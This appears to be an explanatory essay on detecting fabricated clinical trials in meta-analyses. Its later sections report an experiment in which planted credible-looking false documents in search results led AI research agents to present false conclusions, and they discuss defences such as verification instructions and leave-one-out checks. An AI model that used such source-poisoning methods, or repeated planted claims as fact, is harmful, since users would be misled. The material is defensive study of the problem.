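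Leave-one-out analysis also measures only how much each trial changes the average, which doesn't show whether its data are real. A large, careful trial can change the average more than any fake, so high influence is a reason to check a trial first but not to delete it.

In the VITALITY study, published in the *BMJ* in 2025, Xu and colleagues recalculated meta-analyses from 847 systematic reviews after removing retracted trials. The average effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. These figures cover only meta-analyses that had included a retracted trial, so they don't show how many meta-analyses in general are wrong. They also exclude the effect of fake trials that haven't been retracted.

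### Raw data or a checklist

Lawrence, Kyle Sheldrick (a Sydney doctor) and colleagues responded to the problems in the ivermectin trials in a 2021 letter to *Nature Medicine*. They argued that reviewers should leave out any trial whose individual patient data they can't examine, according to Scimex's *Flaws in ivermectin data suggest COVID-19 meta-analyses need rethinking*. The reasoning is that copied patient records don't show up in a table of averages, and a meta-analysis then gives the false averages more authority. Lawrence and colleagues answer the objection that sharing records threatens patients' privacy by saying that researchers can plan for sharing early and anonymise the data, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

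Carlisle's experience at *Anaesthesia* supports the claim that checking spreadsheets reveals problems that aren't visible in summaries. But the rule could exclude many trials. In a sample of 95 trials from Cochrane reviews, 81% failed or possibly failed a check on whether their data were publicly available, though some of the researchers might share data on request. Raw data also wouldn't have fixed every problem with the ivermectin trials. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics* notes that many of the early trials were small and that they differed in dose, timing and standards of care.

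Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, has long had its reviewers assess each trial's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether doctors knew which patients received the drug. These assessments don't detect false data, as Cochrane (2026) acknowledges, because a report can describe perfect randomisation in a trial that never took place.

INSPECT-SR is a tool for that separate problem. It has 21 checks, which Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* groups into four areas:

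| Area | What a reviewer might look for |
|---|---|
| Notices after publication | A retraction or an expression of concern |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | Late registration, or recruitment too fast to be plausible |
| Text and figures | Copied passages or images |
| Results | Impossible values, or numbers that disagree |

Reviewers don't have to prove misconduct to leave a trial out, because an honest but serious error distorts an average just as much. The software bayesma can already record their assessments and exclude trials that fail before combining the rest.

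Before settling on the 21 checks, the developers tried 72 candidates on the 95 trials mentioned above. *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, Rogoszinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that assessors had some concerns about the authenticity of 25% of the trials and serious concerns about 6%. Removing all of these trials would have left 22% of the meta-analyses with none. That share is probably higher than usual, because the study included only meta-analyses with five trials or fewer. None of the meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes that still had a trial gained or lost statistical significance.

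Nobody knows which of the 95 trials were fabricated, so we can't calculate a sensitivity or a false positive rate from these results. Some concerns were probably unwarranted, since Wilkinson and colleagues found that assessors could misunderstand many of the checks. The assessors knew the medical topic well in only 14% of the reviews. The assessment took more than three hours for 42% of trials, though the final tool has far fewer checks.

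The concerns had no detectable relationship to the reviews' risk-of-bias ratings. This fits the ivermectin case, in which a trial with copied patients passed the randomisation check. A reviewer therefore can't save time by checking only the trials with poor ratings.

The trial of the 72 checks doesn't show how far two people would agree, because the second assessor checked the first one's work instead of working independently. Results from a related task, rating bias in trials, give some reason for caution. Dhrangadhariya et al. (2026) measured raters' agreement on 41 trials using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.235 to 1.0 depending on the question, even though the raters had detailed guidelines.

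### What combining tests does to errors

A checklist's accuracy depends on the rule for combining its tests as well as on the tests themselves. Suppose five tests make errors independently, each with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. A genuine trial passes all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so a rule that flags any trial failing at least one test would wrongly flag 23% of genuine trials. A rule that flags only trials failing all five would almost never flag a genuine trial, but it would catch only 0.6⁵, or 8%, of fabricated ones.

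| Flags required | Genuine trials flagged | Fabricated trials flagged | Correct flags if 1% of trials are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 23% | 99% | 4% |
| At least 2 | 2.3% | 91% | 29% |
| At least 3 | 0.12% | 68% | 86% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 8% | 99.96% |

With 21 independent checks, each with a 5% false positive rate, 66% of honest trials would fail at least one, so a reviewer would have to require several failures or weigh them by judgment. Requiring two or three failures looks like a good compromise.

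Real tests aren't independent, however, so the best rows of the table are too optimistic. A single honest mistake can set off several tests at once, as may have happened with the Lebanese ivermectin trial. According to The Hospitalist, one of its researchers told a journalist that the team had analysed a file meant for training a research assistant. If that account is right, one mix-up produced all the duplicates, and the trial would have failed every test for copied or unnatural data. Suppose 1% of honest trials contain a mistake that trips all five tests. The rule that requires five flags would then wrongly flag at least 1% of honest trials instead of one in 3 million, and only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

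Test results are correlated for fabricated trials too. Someone who simulates a whole dataset can pass the arithmetic, baseline and digit tests together, while someone who types in numbers carelessly may fail them all. In an extreme case, 60% of fabricated trials fail every test and 40% pass every test. Each test then has a sensitivity of 60%, and any combination of them also has a sensitivity of 60%, rather than the 99% in the table's first row. Correlation can also reduce the number of genuine trials wrongly flagged. If the false positives all fall on the same trials, flagging every trial that fails at least one test wrongly flags 5% of genuine trials instead of 23%.

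Reviewers can reduce the problem by choosing tests that depend on different things. Copied rows and uneven last digits may have the same cause, but a tortured phrase in the introduction has little to do with either. The Egyptian trial's failures are so persuasive together because they involved its text, dates, tables and patient records. Only a test on known genuine and fabricated trials could show how independent the checks are.

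### Research agents and credible-looking sources

AI research agents now do some of a reviewer's work. An agent takes a question, plans searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested how often such agents accept a false conclusion from a document that looks credible.

The researchers took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark, wrote one false conclusion for each, and checked the conclusions by hand against authoritative sources. One described a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program and claimed that 92% of research groups used it. A language model then produced 5,933 documents supporting the conclusions, written in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. The researchers added these to the agents' private search results, not to the public web. They tested two open-source agent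 programs, each with three different language models, and counted a report only if it presented the false conclusion as its own.

No report contained the false conclusions without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was planted. Planting more made little difference, with 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. Position in the search results also had little effect.

The documents' appearance and timing mattered more. With three documents allowed, those written like a scientific paper succeeded 61.0% of the time and social media posts 37.5%. Documents that arrived with the first search succeeded in 40.5% of cases, compared with 85.5% for those that arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Early documents probably did worse because the agent still had research to do and so had more chances to find better evidence.

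These rates are for agents searching a contaminated pool, where at least one planted document turned up in 72% to 98% of tasks. They don't show how often a planted page would reach an agent on the open web. Many of the false conclusions also concerned things that don't exist, so there may be few genuine sources about them. This makes the test more like a data void than a medical question with forty trials.

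Google's Gemini Deep Research, which kept its normal web search, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. But Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents as local files, and an agent may reasonably give more weight to a user's files than to a stranger's website.

The agents' models could often recognise the falsehoods when asked directly. Before the experiment, five models with web search had judged every document false, and three of them later powered the agents that accepted the conclusions. This suggests that agents need a separate step to check a source before using it. But the researchers had discarded any document that a model failed to recognise as false, so the perfect score doesn't measure the models' sensitivity. The test also included no genuine documents, so it can't measure the rate of false positives.

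### What an agent could copy from reviewers

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on one of the agent programs. The simpler one added an instruction to treat claims as unverified until a primary source or independent sources supported them. It reduced adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. With the other, a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, and adoption was 20–58%. With both, adoption was 15–62%, and for one model the combination did worse than either defence alone.

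The second agent searched the same contaminated pool, so it could find the planted documents again and count them as confirmation. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness. A reviewing agent that relies on the writer's evidence can confirm that a report is consistent without noticing that its evidence is bad. The paper proposes that agents link each important claim to the passages that support or contradict it. That would make errors easier to trace, but the linked sources could still be false.

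Both defences make errors that are correlated with the original agent's, just as the errors of forensic tests are correlated with one another. A check that draws on outside records should help more. The best evidence is Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment on poisoned datasets, in which a warning and an audit of each dataset's origins eliminated false findings reported without a caveat. Neither experiment tested retraction lists, trial registries or leave-one-out analysis separately, so the case for them rests mostly on how they work for human reviewers.

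Checking for retractions is the easiest step to copy, and VITALITY suggests that removing retracted trials would sometimes change the answer. But an agent that reviewed ivermectin in the spring of 2021 would have found no retraction notice on the Egyptian trial, even though the trial had been online for months.

A trial registry offers earlier warning. An agent could look for a planted trial's registration and compare the date, the number of patients and the planned outcomes with the paper. An attacker can invent a registration number, but creating a registry entry dated several years ago would be harder. The Egyptian team registered their trial only after posting the first results. Many honest researchers also register late, and 56% of the trials in the INSPECT-SR test failed or possibly failed the check for advance registration. A late date should therefore prompt more checks, but a registration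 number that doesn't exist is much stronger evidence of fabrication.

Asking for raw data is harder to automate. An agent that has to answer in ten minutes can't wait for a researcher to reply, and it shouldn't guess passwords as Lawrence did. It could still download any openly shared data, search for copied rows and recalculate the main result. If the data aren't available, it could say so in the report and give the trial less weight.

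Recomputing the answer with each source left out in turn needs no outside records. If an agent's conclusion depends on one planted document, the conclusion should usually disappear when the agent starts again without that document. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, adoption of the false conclusion was 54.7% with one planted document and zero without it. But removing one of three planted documents would barely have helped, since two still produced the false conclusion 59.5% of the time. The planted documents would mask one another, as the two ivermectin trials did.

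An agent could instead leave out whole groups of sources, such as all those with the same publisher, authors or underlying dataset. This would also take fewer tests, because a report with 40 sources has 780 possible pairs to remove but perhaps only ten groups. A conclusion that no longer holds without one group could still be true, because a new discovery often comes from a single laboratory. The agent would have to tell the reader that the conclusion depends on that group, then look for independent evidence.
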